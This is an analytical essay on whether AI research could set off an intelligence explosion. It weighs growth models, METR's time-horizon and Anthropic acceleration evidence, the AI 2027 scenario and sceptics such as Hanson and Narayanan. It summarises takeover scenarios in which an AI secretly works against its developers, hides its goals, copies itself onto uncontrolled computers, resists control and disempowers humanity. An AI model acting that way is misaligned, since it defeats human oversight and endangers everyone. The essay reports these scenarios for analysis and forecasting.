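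Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour and computing power can replace one another. It is above 1 if they do so easily and below 1 if each is of little use without the other. If the two contribute equally at first, and labour then grows a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed, the effective amount of research grows about thirtyfold with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and even infinitely many researchers could only double it.

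Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power and researchers can easily substitute for each other.

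The simplest version of the analysis gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would easily allow an explosion. But models grew much larger over the period, so an experiment close to the size of the best models needed far more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, they got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

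The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion only requires λ to exceed β, as before. If it is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, which means ideas get easier to find as research advances. A fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between them. The employee counts include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed it was always one third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much computing power as its final training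 runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the results, but a change in the ratio over the years would. The estimate based on large experiments is more vulnerable to such a change because it treats the number of those experiments as constant.

Whitfill and Wu got similar results when they left out 2024 or used only DeepMind's data. But when they calculated the price of computing differently, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but the estimate crossed the boundary at 1, though it is too close to 1 to be clearly below it.

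Better data might still not settle what AI systems could do as researchers. Developers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to get much more out of small experiments. If so, the historical need for large experiments would partly reflect the limits of human researchers. Alternatively, some methods might work only at full size, and even very capable AI researchers would need full-sized tests to identify them.

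### Whether a smooth takeoff needs an exact law

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) thought he could rule out most smooth takeoffs without estimating anything. He compared self-improvement to using the interest on a bond to buy more bonds, which produces exponential growth instead of a steady income. Once an AI's improvements go back into the process that makes them, he argued, they should either peter out quickly or accelerate sharply. A smooth takeoff would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns", which he considered unlikely.

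The equation supports him on exactly exponential growth, which requires r to be precisely 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge. But a smooth takeoff doesn't have to be exponential. With r at 0.8, the AI in the table becomes 32 times as capable in five years and 243 times in ten, so its growth neither peters out nor explodes. Growth curves with r close to 1 also take a long time to separate. After five years, capability is 87 with r at 0.95, 148 with r at 1 and 315 with r at 1.05, and even the last curve doesn't reach infinity until year 20.

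The pace also depends on k, which has no special value. If k is 0.1 per year instead of 1, the AI with r = 1.2 takes fifty years to reach infinity instead of five. One reader of Yudkowsky's post similarly objected that the growth constant in his bond equation could take any value and that no threshold separated fast growth from slow.

Growth can become exponential without a coincidence if generations reach a minimum length and each improves on the last by about the same percentage, whatever the growth was like before. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument about the shape of the curve, although exponential growth could still be too fast for people to follow.

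In the comments, Yudkowsky defended his claim that the pace was unlikely to suit people by saying that only a tiny fraction of possible speeds would. A reader asked how he could know this if, as he also said, no mathematics could predict a takeoff. He answered that astronomers can estimate the size of the gap an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without knowing exactly where the asteroid will go. They can, but they also know roughly how the asteroid's possible paths are distributed, and Yudkowsky had no comparable knowledge about the speed of a takeoff.

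The reader also gave a reason why the pace might suit people without this being a coincidence. Humans would do all the early work, and the AI would still depend on them for a time afterwards, much as Max More had argued in 1998. The chip factories and training runs of 2026 do operate over months and years.

Yudkowsky's better argument concerns sudden gains in resources. He imagined an AI that improves so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years, but then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet or rents a huge amount of computing power. In the growth equation, more computing power raises k but doesn't change r, so it can't turn diminishing returns into increasing ones. If λ is 0.7, ten thousand times as much computing power makes everything about 630 times faster, and five years of growth take about three days, even with r at 0.8. A takeoff can therefore be very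 fast without being explosive in the mathematical sense.

He compared such an AI to a pile of uranium, where adding more of the same material can turn a dying chain reaction into a growing one. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* develops the comparison with figures from the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one in the next generation, and grows exponentially if it leads to more than one.

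In Fermi's pile the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The reaction was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of the fragments. Without them the average would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had averaged 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the same return per generation could have produced growth about a thousand times faster, because the generations would have been shorter.

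*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* says in a footnote that it intends no argument by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. The example still shows that a controllable range can be very narrow. Fermi's pile was manageable only while each fission caused, on average, between 1 and about 1.006 further fissions. But reaching a narrow range isn't improbable if someone is aiming for it. Fermi's team did so deliberately, by pulling out a control rod a little at a time, and operators have kept reactors in that range for decades. Yudkowsky points out that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate the threshold, whereas nobody has such a theory of AI. He adds that an AI, unlike uranium, might resist being controlled.

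Better chips could also be a plausible counterpart in AI to the late neutrons. Software improvements might fall just short of sustaining themselves, and better chips might make up the difference. Progress would then keep accelerating, but only as fast as companies could design and manufacture the chips. Forethought's distinction between kinds of intelligence explosion allows for a software loop that is too weak on its own but strong enough when combined with better chip technology.

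Yudkowsky has also applied the idea of a narrow range to levels of ability. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, a wiki page that collects his statements, quotes him on AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He wrote that AI had been about as good as the best human players for "a week in late January". Even an AI that improves at a steady rate will pass through a narrow range quickly, so if he is right, the short time shows how close together the best human players are in ability, but doesn't show whether progress was smooth.

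### What the models leave out

Most of these models keep r constant, although AI is likely to help with some parts of research more than others. Progress may then accelerate only until the parts that AI can't improve become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Ord concludes more broadly that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a finite-time singularity. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by the same amount, progress would look explosive, but capability would never become infinite.

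The most serious omission is intelligence itself, since more efficient software only adds workers of the same quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, if this were right, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's own model separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. This is an improvement, but a share can't exceed 100%, so it can't measure how far an AI surpasses the best human researchers.

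Replacing efficiency with a test score creates another problem. Suppose an AI fails at one task in ten, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand. The average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and becomes infinite if the AI stops making mistakes. Its success rate, meanwhile, goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, and ends at 100%. Both measures describe the same behaviour, but only the first has a singularity. Ord thinks METR's measure of task length has the same weakness. If it became infinite, the AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

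If a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm, so a forecaster can use either to look for a finite-time singularity. But the choice affects whether growth looks faster than exponential, which is the question most forecasts are about.

Chalmers had already left open whether other abilities would keep up with one that improves itself. Computers can automatically check whether a program runs faster, which makes it easy to train AI on such problems, but they can't check a business strategy or a diplomatic proposal that way. Cunningham and colleagues therefore model narrow and broad capabilities separately, and find that narrow capabilities can accelerate on their own.

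*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes Anders Sandberg's 2010 complaint that there was "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Sixteen years later, after much work on efficiency and labour, Ord wrote that modelling the explosion itself was still an important gap.

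## Dated scenarios and the measurements that can test them

A growth equation gives a curve without specifying events, such as who buys chips or what happens in a given month. A dated scenario adds these events, which makes it less probable, and it is easy to underestimate by how much.

### What detail costs

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening, independently of the others. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty steps, it falls to 12%. Someone who predicts only that AI will leave people behind "before long" avoids this added risk of error, but no event can show that they were wrong.

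Readers tend to find a detailed story more likely because it is easier to picture. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events can't be more likely together than either one alone.

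The 35% is the chance that everything in the scenario happens, which can be much lower than the chance of its final outcome. For example, if the scenario includes spies stealing an AI model, the company that built the model may reach superintelligence even if no theft occurs. If a forecaster could list a thousand equally likely futures, and 600 of them contained superintelligence by 2035, each future would have a probability of only 0.1%, but superintelligence by 2035 would have a probability of 60%.

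A scenario can therefore be useful as one sample from many possible paths. Working through it may show its author that the chips would run out, or that two steps have to come in a different order. But one sample can't show how many of the possible paths end the same way. Meteorologists address this problem by running a forecast dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions and counting how many of the simulated storms reach the coast. However, weather models have a long track record, and meteorologists don't select simulations for how good a story they make.

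### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a scenario about an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of the research that leads to the next system. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and he and most of his co-authors belong to a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The team tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", although they knew this meant depicting one of many possible futures.

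| Date | What OpenBrain's AI can do | How much faster its algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 writes code under the direction of human researchers. | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 builds and runs experiments almost as well as the best people, but has weaker judgement about which ones to try. | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is better at coding than any person. | 4 times |
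| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person. | 50 times |

In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best programmers sped up thirty times. OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast, because coding is just one part of research and experiments still need chips. In September the staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. In October a memo about this leaks, the government begins to oversee the company, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, Agent-4 designs a superintelligence before the end of 2027, and AI later kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to a design that people can supervise more easily and reaches superintelligence in 2028.

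A research supplement, whose figures differ slightly from the story's, explains how the last steps could be so quick. It estimates how long human researchers would need for each step without AI: about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, 19 more to reach an AI researcher far beyond any human, and another 95 to reach general superintelligence. It then divides these times by a speed-up that rises from 5 to 2,000. The 95 years of work take less than two months if the speed-up climbs from 250 to 2,000 during that step. If the speed-up stayed at 25, the last two steps would take about four and a half years. The date therefore depends less on the estimates of human effort, which nobody can check, than on whether the speed-up keeps growing.

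In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model behind the scenario's dates. The model predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive by extending METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, whatever the starting length. An AI that can do one-hour tasks reaches tasks of a working month in about 24 months, and an AI that can do only one-second tasks gets there in 39. The forecast therefore depends little on the measured starting length, since an error of a factor of 3,600 would change the date by only fifteen months.

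The authors accepted some of the errors titotal found and revised the model, which moved their dates somewhat later. They defended the accelerating curve by arguing that someone who can carry out a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one. That is plausible, but they had not measured it. They also conceded that a graph they had shared did not show what their model predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade their scenario because it contained dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew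 as fast as in a typical run of their original model, but only two-thirds as fast as in the faulty graph. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends partly on which version the grader uses.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) still saw "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from task length, mainly because nobody knows what length would correspond to an AI that can replace a company's programmers. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

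### A story without dates

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents a different kind of scenario, in which a company trains an AI that reasons for a long time on a huge number of chips and comes to want things its makers did not intend. The AI hides this, gets copies of itself onto computers the company doesn't control, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually uses biology to cripple humanity.

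Yudkowsky and Soares tell this story to give readers a concrete sense of how an AI could win, not as a forecast. They warn that a real superintelligence would probably do something else, since on the chess argument people can foresee the result but not the moves. The story offers one possible route to readers who can't imagine how an AI could get from a computer to power over the world. But if a critic shows that one step wouldn't work, Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the AI would find another way. The details therefore can't count for or against the prediction, and readers can't use them to judge whether events are moving in that direction.

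### How long a task AI can finish

Forecasters have used METR's time horizon more than any other measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is calculated. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software. It then has an AI attempt the tasks and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success.

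*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours about 22 months later, in the autumn of 2028.

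A horizon of 27 hours means that an AI has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person 27 hours. It doesn't mean that the AI works for that long, or that it can replace an employee for three days, since an employer usually wants better odds. In METR's first results, the best model had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success but only about 15 minutes at 80%.

The human times are uncertain too, because METR may have only a few successful attempts at a task, or none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so today's 27 hours could be 12 or 62. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in only about four months. A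 bias that grew with task length would matter more, because it could also make the doubling time wrong. This could happen if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, for example, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test it.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether the time tasks take people is a good unit for measuring AI progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, he found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with length. An AI therefore goes from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This may have made earlier progress look greater than it was, but it can't explain the gains since March 2025, when the best models were already past the half-hour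 mark. Long tasks were also scarce. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. The November update adds longer ones.

The tasks also favour work that a computer can check, which developers can most easily train AI to do. METR has begun to test judgement as well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which experiment to run is closer to these tasks than to fixing a bug, so this weakness could matter a great deal to a loop in which AI does AI research. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

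*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend in METR's time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in AI 2027 were more than a hundred times as long as those the companies observed.

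A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real work stayed that far behind the tests, it would reach today's test results in 18 months, and the takeoff would come later but not more slowly. Naam's more damaging observation is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. But four months is a short period, and the tasks that employees give an AI change as they learn what it can do.

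### Doing part of the research

Even a perfect measurement of AI's time horizon would show only what AI can do, not what happens when a company uses it to build the next AI. Three findings are easy to confuse here: AI does part of the research, AI speeds up the research, and the faster research produces AI that is a better researcher, which raises the speed again. A laboratory could have AI do a quarter of its work and be no faster, because checking the results takes all the time saved. It could also progress twice as fast with AI, year after year, without the speed-up ever growing.

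Anthropic has published the most figures on how much of its research AI does. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

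The amount of code written is a poor guide to progress. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, participants considered a researcher who spends half their time coding and half on other work, with every project needing both in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, this researcher could finish only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. A 45-fold increase in code must therefore include much that was not worth writing before, unless AI has also taken over much of the other work. One participant suggested that people now test many more ideas but find good ones about as often.

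The 26% figure is more relevant, but Anthropic got it by having its own models rate the work. It also measures AI's share of the work rather than how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, since people have to supervise it.

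Asking staff how much AI helps them doesn't settle the matter either. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, thought a staff survey the company relied on provided little evidence, partly because few people took it and partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at estimating their effect.

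### Speeding the research up

To find out whether AI speeds up research, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. The main evidence they could publish was Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

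Faster progress could also have come from more chips, more staff or a new training method. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's figures, which show Claude leading less than 1% of the research as late as February 2026. Such a small share can hardly explain an acceleration that began the previous autumn.

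The result depends on choices that outsiders can't easily judge. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still see a single jump in capability followed by growth at the old rate. Results from the internal models rule out that reading, but outsiders can't test those models.

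According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic also removed the analysis behind this finding. The redactions are understandable, since the company said it wanted to avoid helping its competitors, but they prevent readers from checking the analysis that bears most directly on whether a takeoff would run out of experiments or chips.

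*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. A confidential version, which METR read, was less cautious. It put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

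AI probably speeds up research at Anthropic. The evidence for any particular figure for the speedup is much weaker, and all the evidence comes from one company.

### The forecast moves back to 2027

METR's assessment changed the AI 2027 authors' minds within days. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for the arrival of general human-level AI, but their median estimates were later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median to mid-2028.

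Lifland, Halstead and colleagues went much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026). They all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. From METR's report they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which they consider five months ahead of AI 2027. All but the first multiplier in the scenario's table are higher than 1.7, but they cover only algorithms, whereas METR's figure covers all progress, including progress from more chips.

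The 1.7 follows almost directly from METR's two estimates. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, its share is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Using METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers' models, the same calculation gives only 1.3.

Lifland and colleagues support their forecast with several methods, which give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. One extends the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line. Others extend Anthropic's graph of how much research is automated, or its employees' reports of how much AI helps them. The methods agree fairly well, but most use data from the same company over the same few months, so an error in those data would affect several of them.

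The February date comes from the group's main simulation. In August, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance even in the simulation's most aggressive version. The forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure and looked at what happened next. This is a standard way to update a forecast if the model is sound and the world happened to take an unlikely path. But a result so improbable under the model is also a sign that something in the model is wrong, and the rare runs that reach 1.7 may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but could not reach a firm conclusion.

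### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, thinks people drew two conclusions from METR's assessment that need different evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips, the condition that the growth equation expresses as an exponent above 1. He breaks the loop into three links:

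- More capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour.
- More labour produces more research. Extra labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress while the growth in computing power stayed the same. He thinks this rules out the strictest view, on which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, but chips could still become a bottleneck later.
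- More research produces more capable AI. Part of the recent acceleration came from training methods that happened to yield a lot, so he considers this link only a little stronger than he had thought.

Davidson concludes that the loop "could go either way". Even if it doesn't accelerate, he expects full automation to make AI progress two or three times faster, which would be a large change but not an intelligence explosion. His argument about chips depends on METR's guess that most of the acceleration came from AI labour. If new training methods explain more of it, his argument doesn't rule out the strict view of bottlenecks.

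Researchers have tested the loop more directly in small experiments. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and distinguishes an AI agent that gets better at its tasks from an improvement procedure that gets better at improving agents. An agent's score can rise through a hundred revisions while the procedure that revises it stays the same. The review also cites evidence that the agent with the best score isn't always the one whose successors improve most.

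A fair test starts the original and revised procedures from the same agent, gives them the same budget, and compares how much each improves the agent. Liu and colleagues describe two such tests. In one, a system called MetaRSI-v1 gained 7.2 points in its second round with a revised procedure, against 4.9 with the original. After five rounds, the totals were 26.2 with the revised procedure and 20.7 with the original. In the other, three runs with a research agent produced by a system called AIDE² ended at about 0.780, and three with the original procedure ended at about 0.782, too close to show a difference.

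The MetaRSI result is a small but real example of AI improving the process that improves AI. It doesn't show an accelerating loop, because the gains shrank from round to round with both procedures. Shrinking gains on a test with a maximum score don't prove that returns are falling either, since the last few points may be the hardest to get. The comparison also didn't count the resources used to revise the procedure. In an actual takeoff, revising it would use chips and time that could have gone into something else.

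Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reach a more negative conclusion. They write that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve, and that most self-improvement loops without people in them soon level off. For instance, a model that criticises and rewrites its own answers stops improving after a few rounds. The two papers don't contradict each other, because MetaRSI-v1 is an experiment, not a deployed system. Liu and colleagues likewise find no proof that improvement can keep accelerating.

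AI clearly does part of the research and probably speeds it up, but nobody has shown that the speed-up is self-reinforcing. A company such as Anthropic could apply the same kind of test to its largest models by giving an older and a newer version of Claude equal computing power, having each improve the same starting model, and repeating the comparison with later versions. METR's assessment can't replace this test because Anthropic's chips, staff and training methods were changing at the same time as Claude.

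## Whether sceptics explain why change would stay gradual

Nobody has shown that AI research speeds itself up, but it doesn't follow that change will stay gradual. That is also a forecast, and it will come true only if something holds the pace down. Proponents of the Singularity can fairly ask sceptics what that would be.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson, the best-known critic of local takeoffs, doesn't expect gradual change. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. Three periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls modes, describe the estimates well. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, although brain size isn't economic output.

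| Mode | When it became dominant | Doubling time | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million years ago | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

Industry is dated so late because the old and new growth modes overlap for centuries in Hanson's curve. The economy he described still took about 15 years to double.

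If the next mode is faster by one of the three factors in the table, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. But this result depends on the choice of curve. A simple sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and gives doubling times from about three weeks to four years. Hanson also checked what each curve would have predicted from the data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the next century. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, while the curve he prefers predicted only 22-fold, mainly because his preferred curve put the industrial transition forty years too late.

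He had only tentative ideas about the causes. A new mode might need an economy of a certain minimum size, or a new way of spreading knowledge. The number of scientific journals, for instance, had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, long before the whole economy grew that fast. Either idea might explain why growth jumps, but not why it should jump by a factor of 150 or so each time. His separate argument, that machines could replace most human labour, gives a cause for the next jump but doesn't explain its size either.

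In the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky asked why these transitions occur, why they have resembled each other, and whether the same causes are still at work. He was wary of extrapolating a trend when its causes change. He pointed out that house prices had risen for a long time and then fallen, even without such a change. Hanson's series already includes a change of this kind, since natural selection enlarged brains but people invented farming. Either the pattern is remarkably robust or it is partly a coincidence, and four modes are too few to tell which.

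Hanson replied that the chance of the series not continuing roughly as before was between a quarter and a half. This modest confidence is about right for a trend whose cause nobody knows.

### Why leads might stay small

Hanson gave a much better causal explanation of why no single project would pull away from the rest. In November 2008 he listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead. He had already said that leaks and mutual dependence shrink leads, and he now added shared standards, which help competitors understand what leaks. He said leads grow when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices.

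Hanson cared so much about whether AI needs a few big insights or thousands of small ones because the answer affects how far one competitor is likely to get ahead of another. Suppose a product's quality depends on one choice, which is equally likely to add 100 points or nothing. Two competitors will be 100 points apart half the time. If quality depends instead on a hundred such choices worth one point each, they will be within ten points of each other more than 80% of the time.

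Hanson thought history fitted this account. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, whereas many competitors survived the rise of farming and industry. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

Yudkowsky agreed that all these factors mattered, but he put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output improves its own abilities. A five-point lead will grow if the leader uses it to improve its next hundred choices. Hanson's argument therefore holds only if copying and trade spread improvements faster than the leader can build on them. Even then, all the companies could advance rapidly together, so his account of copying is a reason to doubt that a takeoff would be local, but not that it would be fast.

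### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight Columbia essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, does give a reason why change would stay gradual. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" does not mean minor. They argue that a more capable AI affects society only through a long series of causal steps, several of which are slow.

Narayanan described four stages of AI development and adoption in a July conference talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Developers make models more capable, companies turn the models into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. He compares it to the electrification of factories. Owners gained little when they first replaced steam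 engines with electric motors. It took about forty years to work out that electricity could carry power to any part of the building, and to reorganise factories, jobs and labour laws around that.

He also divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the company can take responsibility for. Writing code was only about a third of the work. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, projects would go 1.5 times as fast.

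Safety adds a further delay. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss systems such as self-driving cars, whose developers have to learn from failures in real conditions. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects.

So Narayanan and Kapoor meet the demand for a mechanism better than most people on either side. They name its parts, put them in order and give a rough time for the slowest. The time is less certain than the order because it is based on a few past technologies. Some barriers also fall faster than others, including some that look like slow human habit. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they reported that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use of the reasoning models rose dramatically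 after OpenAI had the software choose the model automatically.

Slow adoption by existing organisations also doesn't rule out fast growth by new ones. In Hanson's picture of a growth mode, a new sector grows beside the old one at its own pace. If companies built around AI made up 0.1% of the economy and doubled every year while the rest stood still, they would match the rest in ten years. They would still need customers, permits and power stations, but they wouldn't have to wait for an old firm to reorganise.

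This mechanism mainly covers the last of the three steps from today's AI to a transformed world, in which thinking turns into changes outside the computer. Narayanan and Kapoor also apply it to the middle step, writing that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence because the bottlenecks are external. Narayanan's example is that a cure for cancer has to go through years of clinical trials. But a machine could be far better than every human researcher and still have to wait for a trial, which limits what the machine achieves rather than how intelligent it is. Slow adoption matters even less to the loop in which AI improves AI, because an AI company can use its own model as soon as it is ready. Anthropic already has Claude write most of its code.

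Narayanan needs a different argument for the middle step, and he gave one in his July talk. He expects AI to keep improving fastest where a computer can check the answer. Self-improvement could therefore make models much faster and more efficient, but creativity is hard even to test. To replace human creativity in AI research, a company would have to match hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world, not just its own staff. He thought language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections between distant fields that people associate with great discoveries.

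Four months later, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and the community that maintains the proof checker Lean certified it as correct. This fits Narayanan's distinction between tasks, because a computer can check a proof. But it makes "nowhere close" much harder to defend. Narayanan had presented his ideas about creativity as hypotheses that needed testing.

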